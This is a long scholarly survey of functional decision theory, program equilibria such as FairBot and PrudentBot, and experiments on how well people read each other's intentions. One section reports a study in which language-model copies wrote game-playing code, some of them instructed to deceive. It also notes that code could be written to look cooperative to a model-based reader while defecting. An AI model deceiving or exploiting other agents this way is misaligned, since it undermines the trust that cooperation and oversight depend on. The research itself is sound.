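Yudkowsky and Soares say that functional decision theorists do at least as well as causal and evidential theorists in every problem that meets their fairness condition. Schwarz doubts that there is any neutral way to test this. Suppose a blackmailer can tell with 99 percent accuracy whether someone would pay him $100 to keep a secret. He threatens only people he expects to pay. If they refuse, he reveals the secret, which costs them $5,000. He considers 1,000 causal theorists, who would pay, and 1,000 functional theorists, who wouldn't.

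| | Causal theorists | Functional theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Number who receive a threat | 990 | 10 |
| Loss for each person threatened | $100 | $5,000 |
| Average loss across all 1,000 | $99 | $50 |

Among people who receive a threat, causal theorists do far better than functional theorists. Averaged over everyone, functional theorists do better, because the person making threats leaves nearly all of them alone. Schwarz and one of his readers agree on every figure in the table but disagree about which row to use. Schwarz prefers to compare people who face the same problem, however they came to face it, though he admits he can't prove this is the better test. The reader replies that situations in which a functional theorist does worse are rare precisely because she follows functional theory.

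In another of Schwarz's cases, *Procreation*, he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which functional theorists do better. A woman knows that having a child would make her miserable, but she would rather be miserable than never have existed. She believes that her father faced the same choice and followed functional theory. If she follows it too, she has a child and is miserable, because she would probably not exist if the theory advised against having children. A causal theorist in her place has no child and a better life. Greene's experiment also seems to count against her choice. She took up her theory long after her father made his decision, so her adopting it can't have affected whether she was born. Functional theorists therefore need to claim not only that people do best by following their theory, but also that the woman should choose as if her output settled her father's.

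The objection that causal theorists end up poorer can also be raised against functional theorists. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers a lesion that affects which decision rule people use, instead of how much they enjoy smoking. People who use a rule against smoking then tend to be healthier, because they tend not to have the lesion. A functional theorist should apparently smoke anyway, since her health doesn't depend on what other users of her rule decide. The paper extends this case to a concrete version of Newcomb's problem. If the wealth of one-boxers in that version counts against causal theorists, it counts equally against functional theorists.

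Such comparisons are easy to misread. Bentham's Bulldog claims that evidential theorists tend to be healthier in the ordinary lesion case because they smoke less. That would be true if the lesion made people less likely to become evidential theorists. If the lesion affects only how much people enjoy smoking, evidential theorists won't smoke whether or not they have it, and will get cancer as often as anyone else. To compare the theories carefully, we have to specify when people adopted the theory, what led them to it, and whether the average includes people who never faced the choice.

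### Functional theory as a theory of commitment

Bentham's Bulldog's post of June 29, 2026, set off another round of argument. It first said that only one academic decision theorist, Levinstein, accepted functional decision theory (FDT). The blogger then learned that Levinstein doesn't accept it and changed the number to zero. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), published on July 3, quotes the old count, and its writer, a published decision theorist, asks to be added to it. The writer grants that the theory may be poorly defined and proposes a "pragmatic" version meant to avoid the theoretical problems.

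In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, published July 8, Elias Schmied (2026) offers a different way to resolve what he sees as an impasse between the two sides. Defenders on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the theory developed, insist that refusing blackmail makes sense, while Schwarz calls the same advice insane. But both sides agree that if a person could bind herself in advance to refuse, and the blackmailer would foresee this, she should. Schmied therefore suggests that she commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the "great commitment" and the study of what it covers "commitment theory".

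On this reading, the traveler pays to keep faith with his earlier self. He can admit that nothing he does on the doorstep will affect his rescue, and he doesn't need to claim that he is changing the past or imagining false mathematics. Schmied presents the proposal mainly to start a conversation and doesn't think it ultimately works. In his wider series of posts, *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he argues that the full theory needs metaphysical claims and that those claims are true.

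The commitment has to come early enough to affect the predictor's reading of the agent. Soares and Fallenstein showed that an agent who follows causal decision theory and rewrites herself prepares only for predictors whose evidence she can still influence. If the long-dead predictor simulated the woman with the bomb as she was before she made the great commitment, the commitment gained her nothing. Schmied replies to a commenter that this isn't a problem for humans. He may be right about most people, since hardly anyone's past reasoning has been read closely enough for the difference to matter. But the limit still separates his proposal from functional decision theory in principle.

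Another commenter imagines the woman asking why there is a bomb at all. Perhaps her commitment was weaker than she thought, and the predictor knew it. Suppose she had given herself one chance in a million of losing her nerve and taking Right. A bomb is almost certain if she is going to take Right and has a chance of 10⁻²⁴ if she is going to take Left. Once she has seen the bomb, the odds that she will take Right are about 10¹⁸ to 1. An agent who believes MacAskill's description therefore has overwhelming evidence that she won't follow functional theory, though this doesn't tell her which box she should take.

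### How much disagreement remains

Much of the disagreement disappears if we state the question exactly. Most of the writers above could accept the following answers for two cases, one with a reliable predictor who models the agent and one with a driver who can read the traveler.

| Question | Two transparent boxes, million in view | Traveler at home |
|---|---|---|
| Which act leaves more money from here on? | Take both | Keep the $1,000 |
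| Which policy is worth more if adopted before the reading? | Take one | Pay |
| Which policy is worth more if adopted after it, counting only effects? | Take both | Keep the $1,000 |

They still disagree about which answer tells the agent what is *rational*. MacAskill and Schwarz choose the answer about the act. Greene leans toward the answer about policies adopted before the reading, and Yudkowsky and Soares would have the agent choose as if she could still adopt such a policy. Schmied suggests that rationality might have two facets, one for choosing acts and one for keeping commitments. A commenter named Wei objects because he hopes for a single account on which people should always do what is rational. Until someone rules out such an account, he doesn't want to concede that people should force their future selves to be irrational.

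This is partly a dispute about a word, but the traveler still has to decide whether to pay. If he accepts that paying was the better policy and that keeping the money is the better act, he has two correct answers that support different choices. An engineer designing an agent doesn't have this difficulty, because she makes her choice before anyone reads the agent's reasoning.

The theories also divide differently when the predictor doesn't model the agent. If it only checks whether she is Scottish, functional decision theory, like causal decision theory, recommends taking both boxes, while an evidential decision theorist who doesn't already know her nationality may still take only one.

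## Choosing a decision procedure when both sides can read each other's

A programmer can directly choose a computer program's way of thinking by writing its code. Game theorists study this choice in *program games*, in which each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. Each program analyzes the other's source code and then plays one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) gives the example of two programmers, here called Ana and Ben, who must each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed, but would rather both share than neither. The table shows payoffs that fit these preferences, with Ana's first.

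| | Ben's program cooperates | Ben's program defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's program cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ana's program defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ana and Ben chose their acts directly and in isolation, each would gain 1 by defecting, whatever the other did. Both would then defect, and each would get 1 instead of 2.

### A program that cooperates only with its copy

A computer can both run a program and read it as a file. Tennenholtz uses this double role, which he traces to the mathematician John von Neumann, to write this program: "If the other program is the same as this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect."

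Suppose Ana and Ben both submit it. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each programmer gets 2. If Ana submits anything else, Ben's program finds a difference and defects, and she gets at most 1. The same is true for Ben. Neither can gain by changing programs alone, so the pair is in equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. It needs no second round, reputation or outside enforcement. According to Oesterheld's *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), Preston McAfee had described a program like this in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988.

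The two programs compare each other's text, so they defect against each other if Ben adds a comment to his copy, even though the comment has no effect on what the program does. They also defect if Ana writes hers in Python and Ben writes his in C++. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. Ana could add a list of other programs to cooperate with, but she would have to think of them all in advance.

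She could instead write a program that simulates Ben's. But if Ben's program also simulates hers, each will keep simulating the other and neither will finish. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, avoids this with randomness. His program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against it and copies that move. If ε is 0.1 and both players submit this program, a chain of simulations is ten programs long on average. The last program cooperates without running a simulation, and all the others copy it. An opponent that always defects gets 3 one time in ten and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, which is less than the 2 it would get by cooperating. With these payoffs, the program gives opponents a reason to cooperate as long as ε is below one half. Oesterheld compares it to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated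 games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which reads the opponent's code and looks for a mathematical proof that the opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as the proof system doesn't prove falsehoods, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

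When two FairBots meet, both cooperate, but this outcome is harder to predict. Each program's search seems to depend on the other's succeeding first, which suggests that both searches will fail and both programs will defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports asking dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do. All of them either guessed wrong or gave an invalid argument for the right answer.

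The proof, which Barasz and colleagues credit to Vladimir Slepnev, uses a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Let P be the sentence "Ana's FairBot and Ben's FairBot both cooperate".

1. Ana's program cooperates if there is a proof that Ben's does, and Ben's cooperates if there is a proof that Ana's does.
2. Anyone who had a proof of P would have a proof that each program cooperates. So if P is provable, each program finds the proof it is looking for, both cooperate, and P is true.
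3. Step 2 depends only on what the two programs' code says. The proof system can describe that code, so it can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true".
4. According to Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.
5. So P is provable. Both programs find a proof and cooperate.

The fourth step, which uses Löb's theorem, is the main part of the argument, though it seems to prove P from too little. The proof of the theorem constructs a sentence L that is equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose that L is provable. Then the system can prove that if L is provable, then P. It can also prove that L is provable, by checking the proof. Together these give a proof of P, so by step 3 P is true. We have now shown that if L is provable, then P is true. This statement is equivalent to L, so we have proved L. The system can reproduce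 this argument, so L is provable and P follows.

Löb's theorem also limits how far a proof system can prove its own reliability. Critch gives the example of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture about prime numbers. If standard arithmetic could prove the statement "if arithmetic proves the Riemann hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true", it could prove the hypothesis itself, even if the hypothesis were false. FairBot is different because its code makes the corresponding statement about cooperation true, since a proof that both programs cooperate would cause them to cooperate.

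Nothing in FairBot's code makes a proof of defection lead to defection, so there is no matching argument that two FairBots defect. The result reverses for a program that cooperates *unless* it can prove that its opponent will defect. A proof that two copies of this program both defect would make both defect, so by Löb's theorem they do, even though the rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) argues that even the outcome of a single game between readable programs is still counterintuitive and poorly understood. The paper applies this to institutions too, since one company can read another's bylaws.

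### Programs with limited computing time

Barasz and colleagues prove their results for idealized programs that can search proofs of any length, which no computer can do. Critch therefore limits each FairBot to proofs of at most *k* characters, and it defects if it finds no proof within that limit. If *k* is very small, a FairBot can't complete any proof, so it always defects. Critch proves that two of these FairBots cooperate once *k* is above some threshold.

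This works because a proof about the programs has to include *k*, but can be much shorter than *k* characters. The number 10¹⁰⁰, for example, has only 333 digits in binary. The length of the proof the programs need grows roughly with the number of digits in *k*, while the length they can search grows with *k* itself, so the proof fits within the limit when *k* is large enough.

Critch's result also covers programs that differ from each other. He calls a program "fair" if it cooperates whenever the opponent's cooperation can be proved within a certain length limit, and if that limit increases with the length of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate when both limits are high enough.

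"Limited" here means finite, not necessarily practical. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters, so a program that tried them one by one would never finish. A real theorem prover searches more efficiently, but Critch shows only that a threshold exists, not how large it is.

### How four programs fare against one another

FairBot cooperates even with a program that always cooperates, so it gets 2 when it could get 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, which meets both conditions, but defects against an unconditional cooperator, which fails the second.

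The second test needs a slightly stronger proof system. FairBot defects against an unconditional defector because it can't find a proof that the defector cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires assuming that arithmetic is consistent, and arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. PrudentBot adds this assumption for the second test only.

The table gives the payoff to the program named at the start of each row.

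| | Against always-cooperate | Against always-defect | Against FairBot | Against PrudentBot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Always defect | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.75 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The averages assume that Ana is equally likely to meet each of the four opponents. If she expects to meet mostly unconditional cooperators, always defecting does better than FairBot. PrudentBot does at least as well as the other three against every opponent in the table.

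Some people may dislike PrudentBot for exploiting a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues reply with a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold would prefer to stay at home and infect nobody. The virus could have mutated and put her in the hospital, but it didn't, so her payoffs are those of a Prisoner's Dilemma against an unconditional cooperator. Nobody thinks she should cooperate in return by going out and spreading the virus. The example is convincing for viruses, which don't respond to what anyone would do, but less so for a person who cooperates unconditionally on principle. Ana may care about such a person, though, and then the payoffs in the table would no longer describe what she wants.

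No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every possible opponent, because for any program X, someone can write an opponent that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs it can prove would cooperate with an unconditional defector. Against TrollBot, always cooperating gets 2 and the other three programs get 1. TrollBot resembles Schwarz's vengeful demon, because it rewards a program for what it would do in a different game. Barasz and colleagues don't expect anything like TrollBot to arise naturally, which is a reasonable guess but can't be proved from the game.

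### What each program rewards

Each of these programs reads its opponent's code as well as playing against it, but they reward different things. Tennenholtz's program rewards a particular text, so an opponent loses the reward if we add a comment to its code, even though the comment doesn't change its behavior in any game. FairBot responds to what the opponent will do in the game between them. It cooperates with any opponent it can prove will cooperate with it, however that opponent reaches its decision.

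PrudentBot responds to something closer to its opponent's disposition. An unconditional cooperator and FairBot would both cooperate with PrudentBot, but it defects against the first and cooperates with the second because they would treat an unconditional defector differently. A game against PrudentBot is therefore not strictly fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's condition, since the payoff depends on more than behavior in the dilemma at hand. Barasz and colleagues prove that, among programs that choose by proving things about how the opponent acts, any that considers only the opponent's conduct toward itself and cooperates with FairBot must also cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. To tell the two apart, such a program has to check how the opponent would treat a third party.

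Oesterheld (2022) checks whether programs built on different principles can cooperate. He compares FairBot, PrudentBot, his own simulating program, and one by Critch, Dennis and Russell that cooperates if it can prove that its own cooperation would imply the opponent's. All four cooperate with each other once he loosens PrudentBot's second test, which he has to do because the simulating program occasionally cooperates with a defector. Tennenholtz's program cooperates with none of them. So Ana and Ben don't have to agree on a program beforehand, as long as each picks one of these four.

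### Whether the running program makes a decision

The programmer's choice is an ordinary decision. Suppose Ana thinks there is a 60 percent chance that Ben will submit FairBot and a 40 percent chance that he will submit a program that always defects. If she submits FairBot, her expected payoff is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. If she submits the program that always defects, she gets 1 either way. A causal theorist can accept these figures because Ben's program will read and respond to whatever Ana submits. Ana doesn't need to treat her choice as evidence about Ben or as the output of a function that they share.

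The dispute starts once the programs are running. Critch imagines two FairBots on computers in separate rooms that will print their answers at the same moment, so neither answer can affect the other. From a purely causal point of view, Ana's program would therefore do better to print "defect", which would get her 3 instead of 2.

Critch thinks this reasoning is misplaced. Ben's FairBot cooperates only if it has a proof that Ana's program cooperates, so no program can get the 3 by defecting while FairBot cooperates. Critch concludes that causal decision theory is inadequate for programs that can read each other. Functional decision theorists would agree.

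A causal theorist has two replies. The first is that Ana's program doesn't decide anything. Ana decided when she wrote it, and the program is carrying out her instructions, like Schwarz's agent who has bound herself to take one box. FairBot fits this description well because it contains no payoffs. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rose from 3 to 300, it would still cooperate with its copy. Altair (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems*, also says FairBot is not a true instance of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory, because it "wastes" cooperation on unconditional cooperators.

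The other reply is the one Parfit makes about the traveler. Perhaps the program does decide, and decides irrationally, but Ana was right to submit it. This reply matters more for programs that compare payoffs before they act, because it is harder to deny that they choose. We then have to weigh Critch's point that the 3 is unavailable against the causal theorist's usual answer, that the opponent has already finished reading. Critch's theorem doesn't settle who is right, because both sides can accept every payoff in the table.

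The FairBot results also don't show that two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma ought to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues say the results don't show this even for very intelligent agents, because the programs exchange their code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long calculations. They think people's ability to read each other is only slightly like this exchange. FairBot also can't change between being read and acting, whereas the driver fears that the traveler will. Ana can fix her way of thinking before anyone reads it, as Gauthier's constrained maximizer is supposed to be able to do.

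### More than one equilibrium

Readable code makes cooperation possible, but mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If Ben submits a program that always defects, Ana can't get more than 1 whatever she submits, and the same is true for Ben if Ana submits one.

Tennenholtz proves that there are many other program equilibria. In his model, programs may choose at random. Any pair of average payoffs that the players could reach in this way results from some program equilibrium if each player gets at least the amount that the other could hold her down to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that amount is 1.

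For example, both players could submit the same program, which compares the two texts and defects if they differ. If they match, it always cooperates when playing for Ben but cooperates only 75 percent of the time when playing for Ana. Ana then gets 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 3 = 2.25, and Ben gets 0.75 × 2 = 1.5. Ben would prefer an even split, but if Ana has submitted this program, he will get at most 1 by submitting anything else. If he holds out for an even split by submitting the ordinary copy-matching program, the texts differ, so both programs defect and both players get 1.

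So before Ana can choose well, she needs some idea of what Ben will submit. Barasz and colleagues admit that their approach doesn't help with this when a game has several cooperative outcomes, because programs like FairBot turn the game into a bargaining problem without solving it. They add that agreement would be even harder to reach among three programs dividing a prize by majority vote.

These theorems also assume that computing time doesn't affect payoffs. Lance Fortnow's *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time* (2009) proves a more general version in which a player's payoff shrinks as the programs take longer to run.

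### Translucent players

Ana and Ben can read every line of each other's code, but *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) analyzes players who may learn only a little about each other. In its example, two firms each decide whether to sue the other. Suing brings a small gain *r*, and being sued costs a large amount *p*. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each firm gains by suing, whatever the other does.

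But each firm has to discuss its plans with its board, and plans leak. Suppose a firm believes that a decision to sue would leak with probability ε, and that the other firm would then sue too. Suing is worth *r* − ε*p* and not suing is worth nothing, so the firm should hold back if ε*p* is greater than *r*. If suing gains $100,000 and being sued costs $2 million, the firm should hold back if a leak is more than 5 percent likely. With Ana and Ben's payoffs, the threshold is 50 percent, because a player gains 1 by defecting and loses 2 if the other retaliates. Halpern and Pass joke that two countries might benefit from spying on each other.

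In ordinary game theory, a player compares her options while holding the other players' choices fixed. Halpern and Pass let her believe that the others would choose differently if she did. Her choice is rational if she expects no alternative to give her more, given what she thinks the others would do if she switched to it. Unlike in a program game, players don't have to know each other's full plans.

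They then ask which choices are possible if the players are all rational, believe that the others would still be rational even if they themselves switched, and so on. The answer depends on a strict kind of dominance, in which one option *minimax dominates* another if its worst result is better than the other's best. Players can rule out dominated options, then repeat the process with those that remain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation survives because its best result is 2 and the worst result of defecting is 1. Defection survives too, since its best result is 3. Which one is rational for a given player depends on her beliefs about how the other would respond.

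In the story about the firms, those beliefs are causal, because the leak reaches the other firm before it acts. The formal model also allows beliefs that aren't causal. Ana could believe that if she defected, Ben would turn out to have defected all along, although nothing she did could have influenced him. A causal theorist wouldn't let her use that belief to choose. The model shows what follows from a player's beliefs about how others would respond, but it doesn't settle which of those beliefs the player should base a choice on.

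### Language models as programmers

Until recently, nearly all work on program games was theoretical. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had large language models write the programs. The models take Ana's place, and the code they write plays the game.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner first tested whether models can predict what a program will do. They asked models whether each of 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time when they hid the strategies' names and 84 percent of the time when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a meaningless string, so it wasn't just recognizing famous strategies by their labels. Models did worse on programs that act at random. These scores don't show how well models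 would predict two programs that analyze each other, because the opponent in this test never reads anything.

In the main experiment, copies of Kimi K2 played in pairs. In each of ten stages, both copies wrote a program that could read the opponent's current code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Before writing its next program, each copy could study its opponent's previous one. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some copies only to maximize their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. They ran each pairing ten times in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and in a game where players collect colored coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking the wrong color.

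Models of every type generally scored best against the cooperative models, which lost some points to exploitation, but not many. The deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents. Programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterward. In the repeated dilemma, the programs also became simpler as the models settled on variants of tit for tat.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average scores to simulate a population in which successful types become more common. In the coin game, the pure score-maximizers took over. In the repeated dilemma, an entirely cooperative population and an entirely deceptive one were both stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix, as in Gauthier's model.

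The experiment is good evidence that language models can write working strategies and adapt them to code they have read. It is much weaker evidence about cooperation in a single round, which Tennenholtz's program and FairBot are designed to achieve. Over ten rounds, a program can reward cooperation by responding to the opponent's moves, without reading any code, and the drop in code reading suggests that the programs mostly did this. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also point out that tit for tat is common in the text that models learn from. They describe the stable populations as approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions given to one model, and some other program might have beaten all the programs it wrote.

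*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes a more direct use of language models in program games. A model would read the other side's program and estimate what it will do, instead of searching for a proof. This would avoid the impossibly long searches but lose FairBot's guarantee that no opponent can trick it into cooperating and then defect, unless arithmetic proves something false. An opponent could write code that looks cooperative to the model but defects.

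## Estimating how well people read one another and what they reward

FairBot can search its opponent's code for a proof, but a driver in the desert has only a stranger's face and a few minutes of conversation to go on. The earlier calculations assumed that the driver judges nine travelers out of ten correctly. They also left open whether real lenders care how a borrower thinks or only whether the borrower will repay. Psychologists and economists have run experiments on both points, mostly with small sums of money at stake.

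### Predicting a stranger's choice

In 1993, the economist Robert Frank and the psychologists Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan put 99 strangers into groups of three. Each group talked for 30 minutes, knowing that each person would then play one round of the Prisoner's Dilemma with each of the other two. Players could promise to cooperate, but the promises weren't binding. The payoffs were the same as Ana and Ben's, in dollars. Each player also predicted what the other two would do, and the 198 predictions were more accurate than chance.

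In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) point out that players in this experiment who meant to defect had a reason to seem cooperative, as a cheating traveler does. They ran three similar studies and combined the results with those of the original and two earlier replications. They measured accuracy with an *odds ratio*, which is the odds that a player predicts cooperation when her partner will cooperate, divided by the odds that she predicts it when he will defect. A ratio of 1 means that her predictions are unrelated to what he will do.

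| Study | People | Minutes of talk | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brosig (2002), reanalyzed | 143 | 10 | 2.58 | 1.67 to 4.00 |
| Sparks and colleagues, first study | 60 | 25 | 0.90 | 0.47 to 1.73 |
| Sparks and colleagues, second study | 84 | 30 | 2.19 | 1.03 to 4.64 |
| Sparks and colleagues, third study | 158 | 10 to 20 | 4.00 | 1.69 to 9.50 |
| All six studies together | 702 | 10 to 30 | 2.19 | 1.34 to 3.57 |

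The results differ between studies by more than chance would explain. The first of the new studies, which had the largest groups, found no sign that people could read each other. The third found the strongest effect, but its players knew their choices would become known. Without the third study, the pooled ratio falls to 1.99. All these figures leave out players who announced they would defect, because their partners always believed them.

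The pooled odds ratio of 2.19 reflects a smaller difference in predictions than it may suggest. Suppose a player meets 100 partners, of whom 66 will cooperate, and wrongly expects 70 percent of the defectors to cooperate. (Players in the new studies did tend to expect too much cooperation.) At that odds ratio, she expects about 84 percent of the cooperators to cooperate.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
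|---|---|---|
| She expects cooperation | 55 | 24 |
| She expects defection | 11 | 10 |

She predicts 65 of the 100 partners correctly. If she guessed at random, predicting cooperation as often as she does now, she would get about 59 right, so she does better than chance. But she would get 66 right by expecting everyone to cooperate. When she expects a partner to cooperate, the chance that he will is 70 percent, compared with 66 percent for a partner she knows nothing about.

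A hit rate is therefore hard to interpret unless we also know how often people cooperate. In Sparks and colleagues' first study, players who already knew each other made correct predictions 70 percent of the time, below the 74.5 percent expected by chance. The acquainted players in Brosig's study were right every time. Both groups were too small to show whether friends read each other better than strangers do.

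### When nobody mentions the game

The figure of 66 cooperators in 100 comes from an experiment in which people apparently couldn't read each other. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during “Small Talk” with Strangers* (Manson, Gervais and Kline, 2013), 105 students chatted in groups of three for ten minutes without being told that a game would follow. Each student then decided whether to keep $3 or transfer it to a partner, who would receive double. They transferred it in 136 of 206 decisions. They also earned $1 for each correct guess about the others' choices, but their guesses were no better than chance.

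Manson and colleagues also showed videos of the conversations to other students. Those who knew what they would have to predict did no better than chance. Those who didn't know did better, but were reliably accurate only about people of the opposite sex. An earlier experiment had linked four gestures with selfish play: crossing the arms, leaning back, touching the hands and touching the face. None of them predicted defection here.

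These results may differ from Frank's because of what people talked about. If players discuss the game and make promises, their partners can look for signs of lying, which Manson and colleagues consider a different task from spotting a defector during small talk. Looking for signs of lying is much closer to what the driver does when she asks the traveler whether he will pay, so the announced games are the better guide to her accuracy. The small-talk experiment tells us more about how accurately an employer or neighbor judges someone before either of them knows what will depend on that judgment.

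Choices in the small-talk experiment also depended on the partner. Students cooperated more often with partners whom others rated as good-looking, and students who scored high on a psychopathy questionnaire were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had interrupted them a lot. So an observer who correctly identified a student's general tendency to cooperate could still have been wrong about how that student would treat a particular partner.

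### How much accuracy is enough

Whether people read each other well enough depends on what is at stake. Suppose the driver is no better at reading people than the player in the example, and trusts 84 percent of travelers who will pay and 70 percent of those who won't. A traveler who keeps his word can then expect 0.84 × $999,000 = $839,160, and one who recalculates in town can expect 0.70 × $1,000,000 = $700,000. Keeping his word is still better by $139,160, even though the driver misjudges most of the travelers who won't pay.

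Trustworthiness is less easily rewarded when two strangers play for $3. With these payoffs, Gauthier's condition requires that people trust a constrained maximizer more than twice as often as a straightforward one, even if nearly everybody is constrained. In the example, they trust her only 1.2 times as often. If observers were more suspicious and trusted only 5 percent of defectors, the pooled odds ratio implies that they would trust about 10 percent of cooperators. That barely meets the condition, and only if almost everyone cooperates. So if people read each other about as well as these players did, Gauthier's argument fails for a single small exchange between strangers. It may still succeed among people who have known each other for years, since none of these studies reliably measured how well such people read each other.

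### The envelope game

The driver wants to know what the traveler will do, but the lender seems to want something else, since he turns away people who merely ask themselves whether repaying is worth it. Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without looking*, explain why an observer who cares only about conduct might still reject people for considering whether cooperating is worth it. In their opening example, we are impressed by a colleague who immediately agrees to proofread a paper, and a little suspicious of one who first asks how many pages it has.

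Their model is a repeated game between two players. Applied to a borrower and her lender, each round goes as follows:

1. Chance determines how much she would gain by defaulting this time. The amount is usually low but occasionally high, and it is written on a note in a sealed envelope.
2. She decides whether to look in the envelope.
3. She repays or defaults.
4. The lender, who has seen whether she looked and whether she repaid, continues the relationship or ends it. If he continues, there is another round with probability *w*.

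The borrower gets *a* from a round in which she repays. If she defaults, she gets *c*ₗ when the temptation is low, which happens with probability *p*, and *c*ₕ when it is high. The lender gets *b* if she repays and a negative amount, *d*, if she defaults. Hoffman and colleagues assume that *pb* + (1 − *p*)*d* is less than zero, so the lender would rather not deal with someone who repays only when the temptation is low.

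Suppose the lender leaves if she either looks or defaults. If she never does, she can expect *a* + *wa* + *w*²*a* and so on, which adds up to *a*/(1 − *w*). If she looks, she will lose him anyway, so she may as well default and take whatever is in the envelope. On average this gives her *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ. Repaying without looking is therefore an equilibrium if

*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *pc*ₗ + (1 − *p*)*c*ₕ

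If the lender leaves only when she defaults, she loses nothing by looking, and will default whenever the amount in the envelope is worth more than the relationship. She will therefore keep repaying only if the relationship is worth at least as much as the *highest* temptation (*a*/(1 − *w*) ≥ *c*ₕ).

For example, suppose each loan she repays is worth $1,000 to her and $1,000 to the lender, and there is a 90 percent chance of another round. Defaulting gains her $4,000 with 90 percent probability and $40,000 with 10 percent probability, and costs the lender $20,000 either way. The relationship is worth $1,000/0.1 = $10,000 to her. The average gain from defaulting is 0.9 × $4,000 + 0.1 × $40,000 = $7,600, which is less than $10,000, so she does best to repay without looking at how much she could gain. But if she could look freely, she would default whenever the gain was $40,000, because that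 is more than the relationship is worth to her.

| What the borrower does | Lender leaves if she looks or defaults | Lender leaves only if she defaults |
|---|---|---|
| Repays without looking | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Looks, and always repays | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Looks, and repays only when the temptation is low | $4,900 | $25,789 |
| Always defaults | $7,600 | $7,600 |

The last column shows why the lender should care whether the borrower looks. A borrower who knows that the lender will tolerate looking does best by waiting for the $40,000, and the lender then loses about $5,800 on average. The lender gains $10,000 with a borrower who never looks.

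### Whether the lender rewards the reasoning

This lender responds to reasoning even when the act is held fixed. If two borrowers both repay this month, he will drop the one who opened her envelope, so his treatment of them fails the fairness condition. He drops her because a borrower who looks this month will probably default in some later month when the temptation is high, not because he objects to calculation in itself.

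The model also predicts when he should stop caring whether she looks. If the chance of another round rises to 98 percent, the relationship is worth $50,000 to her, which is more than any temptation, so he can let her look. If a default costs him only $5,000, he gains an average of 0.9 × $1,000 − 0.1 × $5,000 = $400 a round even from a borrower who gives in to the big temptation, so he can lend to her too. Hoffman and colleagues say this is why we needn't mind a strategic business partner if he would gain little from cheating us compared with what the partnership is worth to him. A lender who still turned her away in these cases would have to dislike calculation in itself.

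Unlike the traveler, the borrower acts before the other person has responded. When she repays without looking, the lender has yet to respond, and repaying is worth $10,000 to her while defaulting is worth $7,600 on average. She therefore never does anything she believes will be worse for her, and a causal theorist can follow this strategy throughout. The model explains why uncalculating people do well in continuing relationships, but it doesn't help Gauthier show that the traveler should pay a driver he will never see again.

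Hoffman and colleagues extend the model to people who meet only once. In this version, the chance of meeting again varies, and a player learns it only if she looks. She may do best never to look. But this doesn't describe the traveler on his doorstep, who already knows whether he will meet the other person again.

The model works only if looking is hard to hide. Frank had suggested that love and similar emotions commit people to their partners, and critics replied that people could evolve to be in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues think it more realistic to assume that nobody can look while appearing not to. They note that people who deliberate take longer, ask questions, and may blush or stammer. Their assumption is plausible for the colleague who has to ask about the number of pages, but much less so for a borrower who can do her sums and make up her mind at home before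 going to the bank.

There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the borrower always defaults and the lender always leaves. If the lender is going to leave anyway, the borrower gains nothing by refusing to look.

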